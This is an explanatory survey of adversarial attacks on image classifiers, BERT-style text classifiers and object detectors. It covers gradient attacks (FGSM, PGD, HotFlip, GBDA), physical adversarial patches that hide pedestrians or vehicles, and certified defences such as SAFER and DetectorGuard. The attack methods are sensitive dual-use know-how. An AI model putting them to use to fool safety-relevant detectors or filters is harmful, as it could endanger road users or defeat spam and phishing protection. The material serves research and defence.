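# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and object detectors, compared with attacks on image classifiers

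## Adversarial examples, text classifiers and object detectors

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input, within limits the attacker accepts, so that the model makes a mistake. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier, which assigns one label to a whole picture, switches from the right label to a wrong one. Researchers have built similar attacks on text classifiers, which sort reviews, emails or posts into categories, and on object detectors, which draw a labelled rectangle around each car or pedestrian in a scene.

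Most of the vocabulary and methods come from image classification, but spam filters were attacked earlier. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against them back to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they had chosen. AlexNet labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked unchanged.

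The direction of a change matters far more than its size, so random noise is much less effective than an adversarial change. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small classifier's accuracy to zero with changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

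### Two ways to attack an image classifier

Write x for the list of pixel values, y for the correct label and θ for the model's parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε caps the largest change to any pixel value, which is called the max norm or L∞ norm of δ. The images within this limit form the perturbation set. Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that would cause a given error, but most later work fixes ε and measures how much error changes within that limit can cause.

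In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why a tiny ε is enough. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. With n values and an average weight size of m, the sum rises by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the sum rises by about 10.5. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move the sum by about 0.03, because they mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not plain weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same method to work. NIST mentions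 another possible explanation, that models rely on patterns in the data that do not match human perception.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the trick directly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker runs the image through the network to get the loss, then runs the calculation backwards to get the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Each pixel value then moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, whatever the gradient's size. Any value that leaves the valid range (0 to 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image) is set to the nearest end of it. To steer the model towards a chosen wrong label t, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents this variant alongside the original.

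This single step changed the label GoogLeNet gave a photograph when ε was 0.007, roughly the smallest brightness change an 8-bit image can record. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25, which still leaves the digits legible. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong.

One big step is crude, since the gradient at the starting image can be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

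xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has strayed too far to the edge of the perturbation set. Take a pixel with value 120, a limit of 8 and a step size of 2. The attack begins at a random point between 112 and 128, say 125. If the gradient there is positive, the pixel moves to 127. The attacker computes a fresh gradient on the whole altered image, and if it is still positive the pixel moves to 129, one too many, so the projection puts it back at 128. All the other pixels go through the same routine at the same time. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

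Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the extra steps strengthen an attack. They used adversarial training, a defence in which a network is trained on adversarial examples, in this case made with PGD. They tested the network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same limit of 8. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better.

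That is still a conjecture about search, and the general difficulty remains. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the true worst case over a perturbation set usually can't be computed. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on a model's robustness, which a better attack can only lower.

### From words to a label

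Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline* divides text classification into three steps: preprocessing, the model and postprocessing. In preprocessing, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each number in a table it learned in training. Its layers repeatedly mix these vectors, so the final vector for "bank" depends on whether "river" or "loan" appears nearby. Postprocessing turns the model's output into a probability for each label. Hugging Face's example classifier labels "I hate this so much!" negative with a score of 0.9995.

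Many of the models under attack in this field descend from BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained on unlabelled text and then turned into a classifier by adding one output layer. BERT puts a special classification token in front of the text, and the final vector for that token stands for the whole input. In the smaller version this vector, C, has 768 numbers. A matrix W with one row of 768 weights per class converts it into one raw score per class, and *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025) writes the last step as

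Z = softmax(CWᵀ),

where softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. Raw scores of 3 for positive and −1 for negative become probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02.

After a text classifier looks up each token's vector in a table, the rest of its computation is differentiable, so an attacker who has the parameters can compute a gradient for every vector. But a slightly changed vector almost never matches the vector of an actual word, so the attacker has to search among whole-word replacements.

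Small classifiers can still be useful even though large language models can also classify text. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives typical decision times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialized model and half a second to five seconds for a language model that generates its answer word by word. Larger models are also not always more accurate. *TabiBERT* (2025) cites a comparison with matched data and architecture in which an encoder (the BERT type of model) with 400 million parameters scored 91.3 on a standard inference test, while a text-generating model with a billion parameters scored 89.9.

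Two numbers usually summarize an attack on a classifier. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed, and after-attack accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the documentation of an open-source library for such attacks, describes a test on 200 film reviews using DeepWordBug, a method that introduces small misspellings. The classifier got 43 reviews wrong before the attack, so DeepWordBug was tried on the other 157 and succeeded on 128. The ASR was therefore 128 of 157, or 81.5%, and after-attack accuracy was 29 of 200, or 14.5%. A successful attack changed 15.5% of the words on average, about three in a typical review of 19 words.

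Both numbers are hard to interpret without their denominators. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack counts as a success only if the model classified the original input correctly. If every wrong answer after the attack counted, the same run would have a success rate of 171 out of 200, or 85.5%.

### From an image to a list of boxes

An object detector has to output a list of objects whose length isn't known in advance. Images in COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, contain seven labelled objects on average and as many as 63. Most detectors therefore generate far more candidate boxes than there are objects and discard nearly all of them.

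Faster R-CNN is the classic two-stage detector. A convolutional network first converts the image into a coarse grid of features. At each grid position, a small sub-network evaluates nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, it outputs a correction to the box's position and an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. A grid of 40 by 60 positions yields 21,600 candidates. Most are discarded, and typically 300 proposals go on to the second stage, according to *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016). The second stage assigns each proposal a class and adjusts the box's edges.

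One-stage detectors such as YOLO and RetinaNet skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes directly from a fixed grid. Many versions of YOLO multiply the class probability by a separate objectness score, while RetinaNet uses class scores alone. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian can therefore lower a single objectness score for each box in detectors that have one, but must target the class scores in those that don't.

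These detectors all tend to put several boxes on the same object. To remove the duplicates, they need a measure of overlap, usually intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one is shifted 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share a strip of 50 by 200, or 10,000 pixels. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 10,000 = 30,000 pixels, so their IoU is one third. With a shift of 20 pixels, it would be two thirds.

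Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this measure to prune the list. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the most confident remaining box. At a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the box shifted by 20 pixels but keeps the one shifted by 50, so the detector would report two objects. Faster R-CNN applies NMS to its proposals and again to its final detections. RetinaNet and the classic YOLO designs need it at the end.

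Transformer detectors can work without NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which outputs a fixed number of predictions at once, more than any normal scene requires, and assigns the surplus ones to a "no object" class. During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one prediction and penalizes any other prediction of that object. This pairing, rather than the transformer itself, teaches the network not to produce duplicates. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) replaced one-to-one pairing in a DETR-type detector with a simple overlap rule, which improved accuracy and sped up training but made NMS necessary again.

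IoU is also used to determine whether a detection is correct. A predicted box matches a true one if the class is right, the IoU reaches a threshold (often 0.5) and no box with higher confidence has already been matched to the object. With a threshold of 0.5, a predicted box 100 pixels wide can be shifted sideways from a true box of the same size by up to 33 pixels and still match. At 34 pixels, the prediction counts as a false positive and the object counts as missed.

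Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match, and recall is the share of true objects that some box matches. Suppose a test set holds four pedestrians, and the detector returns five boxes with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, of which the first, second and fourth match. Going down the list gives these values:

| Boxes counted | Latest box matches? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
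| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. The simplest way to calculate it is to take the precision each time the detector finds another pedestrian, multiply it by the quarter that pedestrian adds to recall, and sum the results, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or about 0.69. The fourth pedestrian contributes nothing because the detector never found them. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes, and the COCO version also averages over several IoU thresholds.

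A hiding attack makes a detector miss an object that is present. If it removes the box with confidence 0.95, average precision drops to 0.42. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is absent. If it leaves the five boxes unchanged and adds a phantom pedestrian with confidence 0.99, average precision drops to 0.44. For a car, failing to see a pedestrian and braking for an imaginary one lead to very different accidents, but the two attacks have nearly the same effect on mAP. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists more specific measures alongside the fall in mAP, including the share of objects that disappear and the increase in false detections.

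### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

An attack success rate of 90% could reveal a serious weakness or have little practical importance, depending on what the attacker was allowed to do. This is why researchers define a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes.

An attacker may seek any error (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Often only errors in one direction matter. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care about the reverse. Similarly, a spammer only needs spam to pass as legitimate email.

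Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model and what access they have to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD require. An attacker without this knowledge may still be able to submit inputs and read the output probabilities. In a score-based attack, they change the input slightly, observe how the probabilities change, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. If the system returns only its final label, the attacker is limited to a hard-label attack. One such method starts with an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, discarding any step that restores the correct label. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against a classifier.

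In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a surrogate model, without querying the target, and then tries them on the target. When Szegedy and colleagues passed digits altered for one small classifier to another, the second misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. The choice of surrogate also made a large difference in attacks on the hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which all used the same perturbation limit and method (seven-step PGD). The network's accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when the surrogate was a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when the surrogate was trained on ordinary images, compared with 87.3% on clean images.

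White-box attacks are the standard test because they approximate the worst case, not because criminals favour them. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring pictures, without using optimization.

The three kinds of attack differ in what the attacker may change. For images, the cap ε is a convenient proxy for "a person would not notice". Carlini and colleagues concede that such caps match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined test, because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Text has no equivalent, since two different strings are always distinguishable. TextAttack instead distinguishes attacks that alter a few characters,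 so that the text looks almost the same, from attacks that aim for semantic preservation, meaning that the new wording must keep the original sense. Attacks on detectors often use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one region, where pixels may take any value.

Finally, attacks differ in how they reach the model. A digital attack supplies the altered file directly, while a physical one must still work after printing, photographing, and changes in distance and light, so success with digital files doesn't show that an attack will work physically. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reported that a significant fraction of adversarial images still fooled a classifier when viewed through a phone camera. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), however, printing destroyed the changes made by ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks, and the classifier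 recovered. When the attack instead computed its loss on photographs of the printed images, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, but the same images then worked poorly as attacks when given to the classifier as files.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, gives the practical rule that success rates from different threat models or goals cannot be compared directly. Comparing them across tasks is even harder because the inputs, outputs and limits on the attack all change.

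| Task | Input | Output | Natural limit on change | Usual success measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Grid of pixel values, almost continuous | One label with probabilities | Largest change to any pixel value (ε) | ASR, or accuracy under attack |
| Text classification | Sequence of discrete tokens | One label with probabilities | Few edited characters, or replaced words that keep the meaning | ASR and after-attack accuracy |
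| Object detection | Grid of pixel values, often from a camera | List of boxes with classes and confidences | ε for digital attacks; size and position of a patch for physical ones | Fall in mAP, share of objects hidden, false detections added |

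## Theory: the attacker's optimization problem in each task

Attacks on image classifiers, text classifiers and object detectors are all searches through a perturbation set. Write S(x) for the set around an input x, and A(x′) for a number that rises as the model comes closer to the mistake the attacker wants. The attacker then has to

maximize A(x′), subject to x′ ∈ S(x).

For an image classifier, A is the loss on the correct label, and the limit ε defines the set:

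S(x) = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}.

For a text classifier, A can be the same loss, but S(x) is a finite collection of separate texts. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, define it with a synonym table, which gives each word w a set Syn(w) of permitted words, including w itself:

S(x) = {x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ Syn(xᵢ) for every i, and at most R words differ}.

An object detector takes an image, so the pixel limit ε carries over unchanged. A patch needs another set. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, describe it with a mask m that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else:

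x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p.

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and p is the patch, which the attacker chooses freely. The larger difference is in A, because a detector returns many boxes and the attacker must choose which ones the loss covers.

### Why text is harder although it has fewer versions

The number of possible versions can't alone explain why text is hard to attack. If an attacker can keep each word of a 20-word sentence or replace it with one of 50 substitutes, the sentence has 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴, which is too many to try. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the attacker can change each value by at most 8, it has 17 possible levels, so the image has 17³⁰⁷² versions, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. PGD still searches this far larger set well in 20 steps.

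An image attacker can follow the gradient because PGD's projection turns the result of any step into a valid image. In a text classifier, a step along the gradient usually ends at a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) describes one workaround, taking the step anyway and then choosing the word with the nearest vector. After a small step, the nearest word is often the original one, but a large step may end where the gradient no longer describes the loss.

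The best substitute at one position also depends on the words at the other positions, because real classifiers process words in context. If each word instead added a fixed amount to the loss, the attacker could test 50 substitutes at each of 20 positions, 1,000 trials in all, and find the exact optimum by combining the best substitute from each position.

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018), Lei, Wu and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the attacker's objective is submodular for some popular neural text classifiers, meaning that the gain from one more change never grows as other changes accumulate. A greedy attacker, who always makes the best single change next, then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of changes, though that may still be too little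 to flip the label. Two changes that work only as a pair violate submodularity, since the second is worth more once the first is in place.

### HotFlip: estimating a swap from the gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient while considering only real tokens. It represents a token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token a with token b subtracts 1 at a's place and adds 1 at b's place. To first order, the loss therefore changes by the derivative at b's place minus the derivative at a's place.

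The model turns a one-hot vector into a token vector by looking up a row in its table. Write eₐ and e_b for the two rows, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position. By the chain rule, the derivative at b's place is e_b · g, so the estimate becomes

change in loss ≈ (e_b − eₐ) · g.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, the gradient is (2, −1), and the difference between the two token vectors is (0.5, −0.2). The attacker then estimates that the swap will raise the loss by 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2.

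HotFlip takes little computation because it uses the same gradient to rank every possible replacement. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character swaps. Testing them all would take 13,800 runs of the model, but HotFlip ranks them after one forward and one backward pass. To make several changes, it uses a beam search, which keeps a short list of promising altered texts, recomputes the gradient on each, and extends them by one more swap. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, since every later character in the word moves by one place.

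In an attack on a character-level news topic classifier, HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters in each article, using a beam search that kept ten candidate texts. The classifier assigned a wrong topic to more than 90% of the articles with a confidence of at least 0.9. For word-level attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted the swaps because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review ought to change the label. They required the new word to have a similar vector and the same part of speech, and they left common function words unchanged. Under those rules, one or two swaps fooled a word-level sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Both attacks used the same gradient estimate, but the word-level rules permitted very few swaps.

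They also found that adding noise to the character vectors during training protects a classifier less than training it on real character flips. HotFlip succeeded on 98.2% of texts against the ordinary classifier, 87.4% after training with noise, and 69.3% after training with flips. The attacker's problem is easier to solve in vector space, but a model trained to resist vector-space attacks remains vulnerable to altered text.

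The estimate fails when the loss curves between the two tokens. In the example above, the squared length of the difference is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29. If the loss curves downwards with a second derivative of −10 in every direction, the curvature contributes ½ × (−10) × 0.29 = −1.45. The swap would then lower the loss by 0.25 instead of raising it by the predicted 1.2. Ranking swaps by predicted change makes this worse, because it tends to favour tokens whose vectors are far apart, where a straight-line estimate is least reliable.

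A simple fix is to use the estimate as a filter. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) shortlists the 50 tokens with the best estimated loss at each position, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the best true loss. HotFlip's formula is also still used outside attacks on classifiers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose token replacements that make a model's output less useful for training a copy.

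### GBDA: searching over token probabilities

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search for one text with a search for a probability distribution over texts. Its method, GBDA, uses a table of scores with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into probabilities. In each row, the original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and all others start with 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84%.

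The scores are continuous, so the attacker can adjust them by gradient steps. But drawing a token from the probabilities is a discrete choice, and no gradient passes through it. GBDA instead feeds the model a weighted average of token vectors. To get the weights, it adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the scores, divides by a temperature, and applies softmax. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A temperature of 0.1 gives 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the average is almost identical to the first token's vector. A low temperature keeps the averages close to real token vectors, while a higher one gives smoother gradients.

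GBDA has no fixed list of permitted substitutes. It subtracts penalties from the attacker's objective instead:

maximize A − λ₁ · (unlikelihood of the text) − λ₂ · (difference in meaning).

A language model supplies the first penalty, and BERTScore supplies the second by matching the tokens of the two texts using contextual vectors. The term A is based on the margin between the correct label's raw score and its strongest rival's. It stops rising once the rival leads by a chosen amount, so the attack doesn't distort the text further to widen that lead. After 100 gradient steps, the attacker draws up to 100 real texts from the distribution and stops at the first one that the target model gets wrong.

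GBDA cut BERT's accuracy at classifying news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%. BERT-Attack had cut it to 10.6%, but it used only the model's output scores, while GBDA used its gradients. GBDA's distribution can also be used to attack a model without access to that model's gradients. Guo and colleagues optimized the distribution on GPT-2, an early text-generating model, and tested samples from it on BERT, using only BERT's final label. This cut BERT's accuracy to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries per text.

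These figures depend on how well the penalties preserve meaning, and some of the published examples raise doubts about that. In a text about pesticides, GBDA changed "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water to "varying assigned value". This changed the classifier's prediction of whether the sentence contradicts another one, but a careful reader might well change their answer too. In another example, accession talks with Turkey became talks with Barcelona. A penalty only increases the loss for such changes, so the attack can still make one if it does enough to mislead the classifier, whereas a synonym table would exclude it outright.

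GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. It also needs a large table of scores, with six million entries for a 200-token review and a vocabulary of 30,000. The attack works on tokens, but a deployed classifier receives raw text and tokenizes it again, sometimes differently. For example, the tokens "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y". Retokenizing affected about 2% of tokens. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after this step, so these changes don't inflate their results.

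### Detectors: many candidates that move

To hide a pedestrian, an attacker has to account for every candidate box that could produce a detection. Suppose three overlapping candidates have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Normally, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the first and deletes the other two as duplicates. If the attack lowers only the first confidence to 0.10, NMS keeps the box at 0.90 instead, and the detector still detects the pedestrian.

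One suitable objective is

A(x′) = −Σⱼ max(sⱼ(x′) − τ, 0).

The sum runs over all candidates j that overlap the pedestrian enough to count as a detection, sⱼ is candidate j's confidence, and τ is the threshold for reporting a box. In the example, with τ at 0.5, A starts at −(0.45 + 0.40 + 0.35) = −1.20. Suppressing the first box alone raises it to −0.75. It reaches its maximum of 0 only when no candidate exceeds the threshold. An appearing attack needs only one confident candidate in an empty part of the image.

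The proposals that Faster R-CNN passes to its second stage depend on the image, so a small change in the pixels can drop some boxes and admit others that the attacker's loss didn't cover. The gradient doesn't capture these changes, because ranking and deleting boxes are discrete operations. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how *ShapeShifter*, an early attack on Faster R-CNN, gets around this by running the detector forward and attacking all the proposals that survive pruning at once. The attacker then has to repeat the forward pass after changing the image, since the old list of proposals may be out of date. Dense Adversary Generation, a digital attack, also sums its loss over many proposals.

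One-stage detectors are simpler in this respect because their grid of predictions is fixed. The attacker can follow the same outputs from step to step, although the boxes still move and NMS may keep different ones.

### Averaging over views

An attacker who puts a patch on a real object doesn't know in advance which picture the camera will take. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed expectation over transformation (EOT), which puts this uncertainty into the objective:

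maximize the average of A(t(x′)) over random transformations t.

A transformation may rotate, shift, rescale or darken the image, or add noise to it. At each step the attacker draws a few transformations, computes the gradient through each, and averages the results. Suppose brightening one pixel raises A at a rate of 3 in a frontal view but lowers it at a rate of 2 in each of two side views. An attacker who considers only the frontal view brightens the pixel, but the average over the three views is (3 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, so an attacker using EOT darkens it.

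Athalye and colleagues applied this to image classifiers, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. They altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 new random transformations. The classifier returned the target label an average of 96.4% of the time. For three-dimensional objects, the transformation includes drawing the object from a given viewpoint, and the attacker optimizes the colours on its surface. The average success rate for 200 simulated objects was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and correctly in 10.

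An attack that covers a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change. An attack that does well on average can still fail from some views, as it did in the ten photographs where the baseball was labelled correctly.

*ShapeShifter* (2018) extends EOT to detectors. At each step it randomly transforms the picture of the object, pastes it onto a background, and averages the loss over several such scenes. The patch attacker therefore aggregates twice, over candidate boxes within each scene and over scenes. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) tests a defence against a typical patch attack. The patch covers 25% of a vehicle's bounding box, each training step lowers the objectness score over a batch of different views, and a single patch has to hide every vehicle in the dataset. Attackers who intend to print a patch often add a penalty for colours a printer can't reproduce.

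### What a proof can cover when words change

Certified robustness is a proof that no input in S(x) changes the model's output, which no failed attack can establish. The proof requires a set with a definite boundary, which GBDA's penalties don't define. Ye and colleagues used a synonym table to define the set in SAFER, and certified classifiers as large as BERT.

SAFER makes many randomly altered copies of each text, replacing every word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 neighbours (the choice may also be the original word). The base classifier labels each copy, and SAFER returns the most common label. This is a form of randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for images by adding random noise to pixels.

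The proof rests on how much the neighbour lists overlap. Suppose an attacker changes "good" to "fine", and the lists for these words share 90 of 100 entries. Then 90% of the random copies could have come from either text, so no label's share of the votes can move by more than 10 percentage points. With changes to several words, the overlaps multiply:

q = 1 − (overlap₁ × overlap₂ × …).

At worst, the attacker lowers the winner's share of the vote by q and raises the runner-up's by q, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than 2q. For two words with overlaps of 90% each, q is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so a vote of 80% to 20% is enough. For ten such words, q is 0.65, and the lead would have to exceed 130 percentage points, which is impossible.

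SAFER can nevertheless let the attacker change every word at once, because many substitutions do not weaken its guarantee. It builds each word's list by following chains of synonyms. If a whole chain contains fewer than 100 words, all its members have the same list, so their overlap is 100%.

On IMDB film reviews, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of texts with a smoothed BERT, meaning that it labelled them correctly and no permitted substitution could change the label. An ordinary BERT had 91% accuracy on the original reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler, a score-based synonym attack. The method was less effective on Amazon reviews, where a smaller convolutional network reached only 24.92% certified accuracy, compared with 81.16% on IMDB. Longer neighbour lists don't solve the problem. With 1,000 neighbours per word, the same network's ordinary accuracy on IMDB fell from 88.1% to 67.5%, because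 so much random replacement destroys the text.

SAFER's guarantee covers any combination of substitutions from the table, whatever the attacker knows about the model. It holds only with high statistical confidence because the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample. The guarantee does not cover misspellings, inserted or deleted words, changes in word order, paraphrases, or synonyms missing from the table.

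Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended certificates to reordering, insertion and deletion. Each operation has its own kind of random noise and its own certified radius, which is the amount of change the proof tolerates. For reordering, the defence shuffles words within groups of length λ, and the radius is

λ × (winner's vote share − runner-up's vote share).

With groups of 100 words and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 80. The attacker may move words as long as the distances add up to less than 80 places. Swapping two neighbouring words adds 2 to that total. For deletion, a radius of 2 means that the attacker may delete any two words. The radius for insertion is harder to interpret because it measures distances between word vectors. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, at a radius of 2, BERT could withstand about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five closest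 words, but only about 11% of those drawn from the fifty closest.

At the lowest noise setting, Text-CRS with BERT certified 89.6% of IMDB reviews against synonym substitution, compared with 86.4% for SAFER. Zhang and colleagues write that Text-CRS beat SAFER and another method, CISS, in every setting, but their table has two exceptions. The larger is BERT on IMDB at the highest noise setting, where CISS certified 84.0% and Text-CRS 78.8%. These percentages also come without a radius, and certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, until it drops abruptly to zero. The guarantee does not cover changes beyond the radius. Zhang and colleagues did not study character-level typos or whole-sentence paraphrases, but they believe the method could extend to them.

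Deletion noise can also certify robustness to edits without a synonym table. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses it to cover insertions, deletions and substitutions together. Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens and the defence deletes each token with probability p. The defence then deletes all the replaced tokens with probability pʳ, and what remains is the same as if there had been no attack. A label's vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, the bound in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). With p at 0.9 and a vote share of 0.9, four replacements leave at least 0.56, still a majority. With five, the lower bound drops to 0.49, which no longer guarantees a majority.

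Such a certificate covers more texts than a defender should want. Guo and colleagues point out that a single edit, inserting "not", can negate a whole sentence. A sentiment classifier with a certificate for any one insertion provably gives the same label with and without the "not", so one of the two labels is wrong whenever the insertion reverses the sentiment. SAFER largely avoids this problem by using a synonym table, but it covers fewer attacks.

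Voting also takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* compares methods that need less computation with a standard procedure that runs the model 2,000 times per input, and Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 samples per text in their main tests. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the same approach, with random masking and replacement of words, to large language models, where each run takes more computation.

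### What a proof can cover when a patch hides an object

A detector's many outputs complicate proofs of robustness as well as attacks. Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard leaves the ordinary detector in place and adds a second network, which estimates whether each region of the image contains an object. If this network finds a cluster of such regions that none of the detector's boxes accounts for, the system raises an alert.

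The second network is robust because each of its features depends on a window of only 33 by 33 pixels. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore corrupt at most a block of 8 by 8 features, or 64 of the 2,304 in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. The network also sets negative evidence to zero, so an attacker who corrupts a feature can at most remove its support for an object. For every permitted patch position, the proof removes the support of all features the patch could reach and checks whether the rest still forms a cluster over the object. If the object passes every time, Xiang and Mittal's theorem guarantees that DetectorGuard will either detect part of it or raise an alert, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

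The defence costs less than one percentage point of average precision on clean images, but relatively few objects pass. With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, these are the shares of objects with a guarantee against one 32-by-32 patch:

| Dataset | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (everyday objects) | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
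| KITTI (road scenes) | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

The protection is weakest when the patch is on the object, as it would be for someone wearing a printed shirt. This is partly because about 44% of objects in COCO and KITTI are smaller than the patch, and a patch that covers an object completely leaves nothing to detect. The test is also strict, since an object fails certification if even one patch position is vulnerable.

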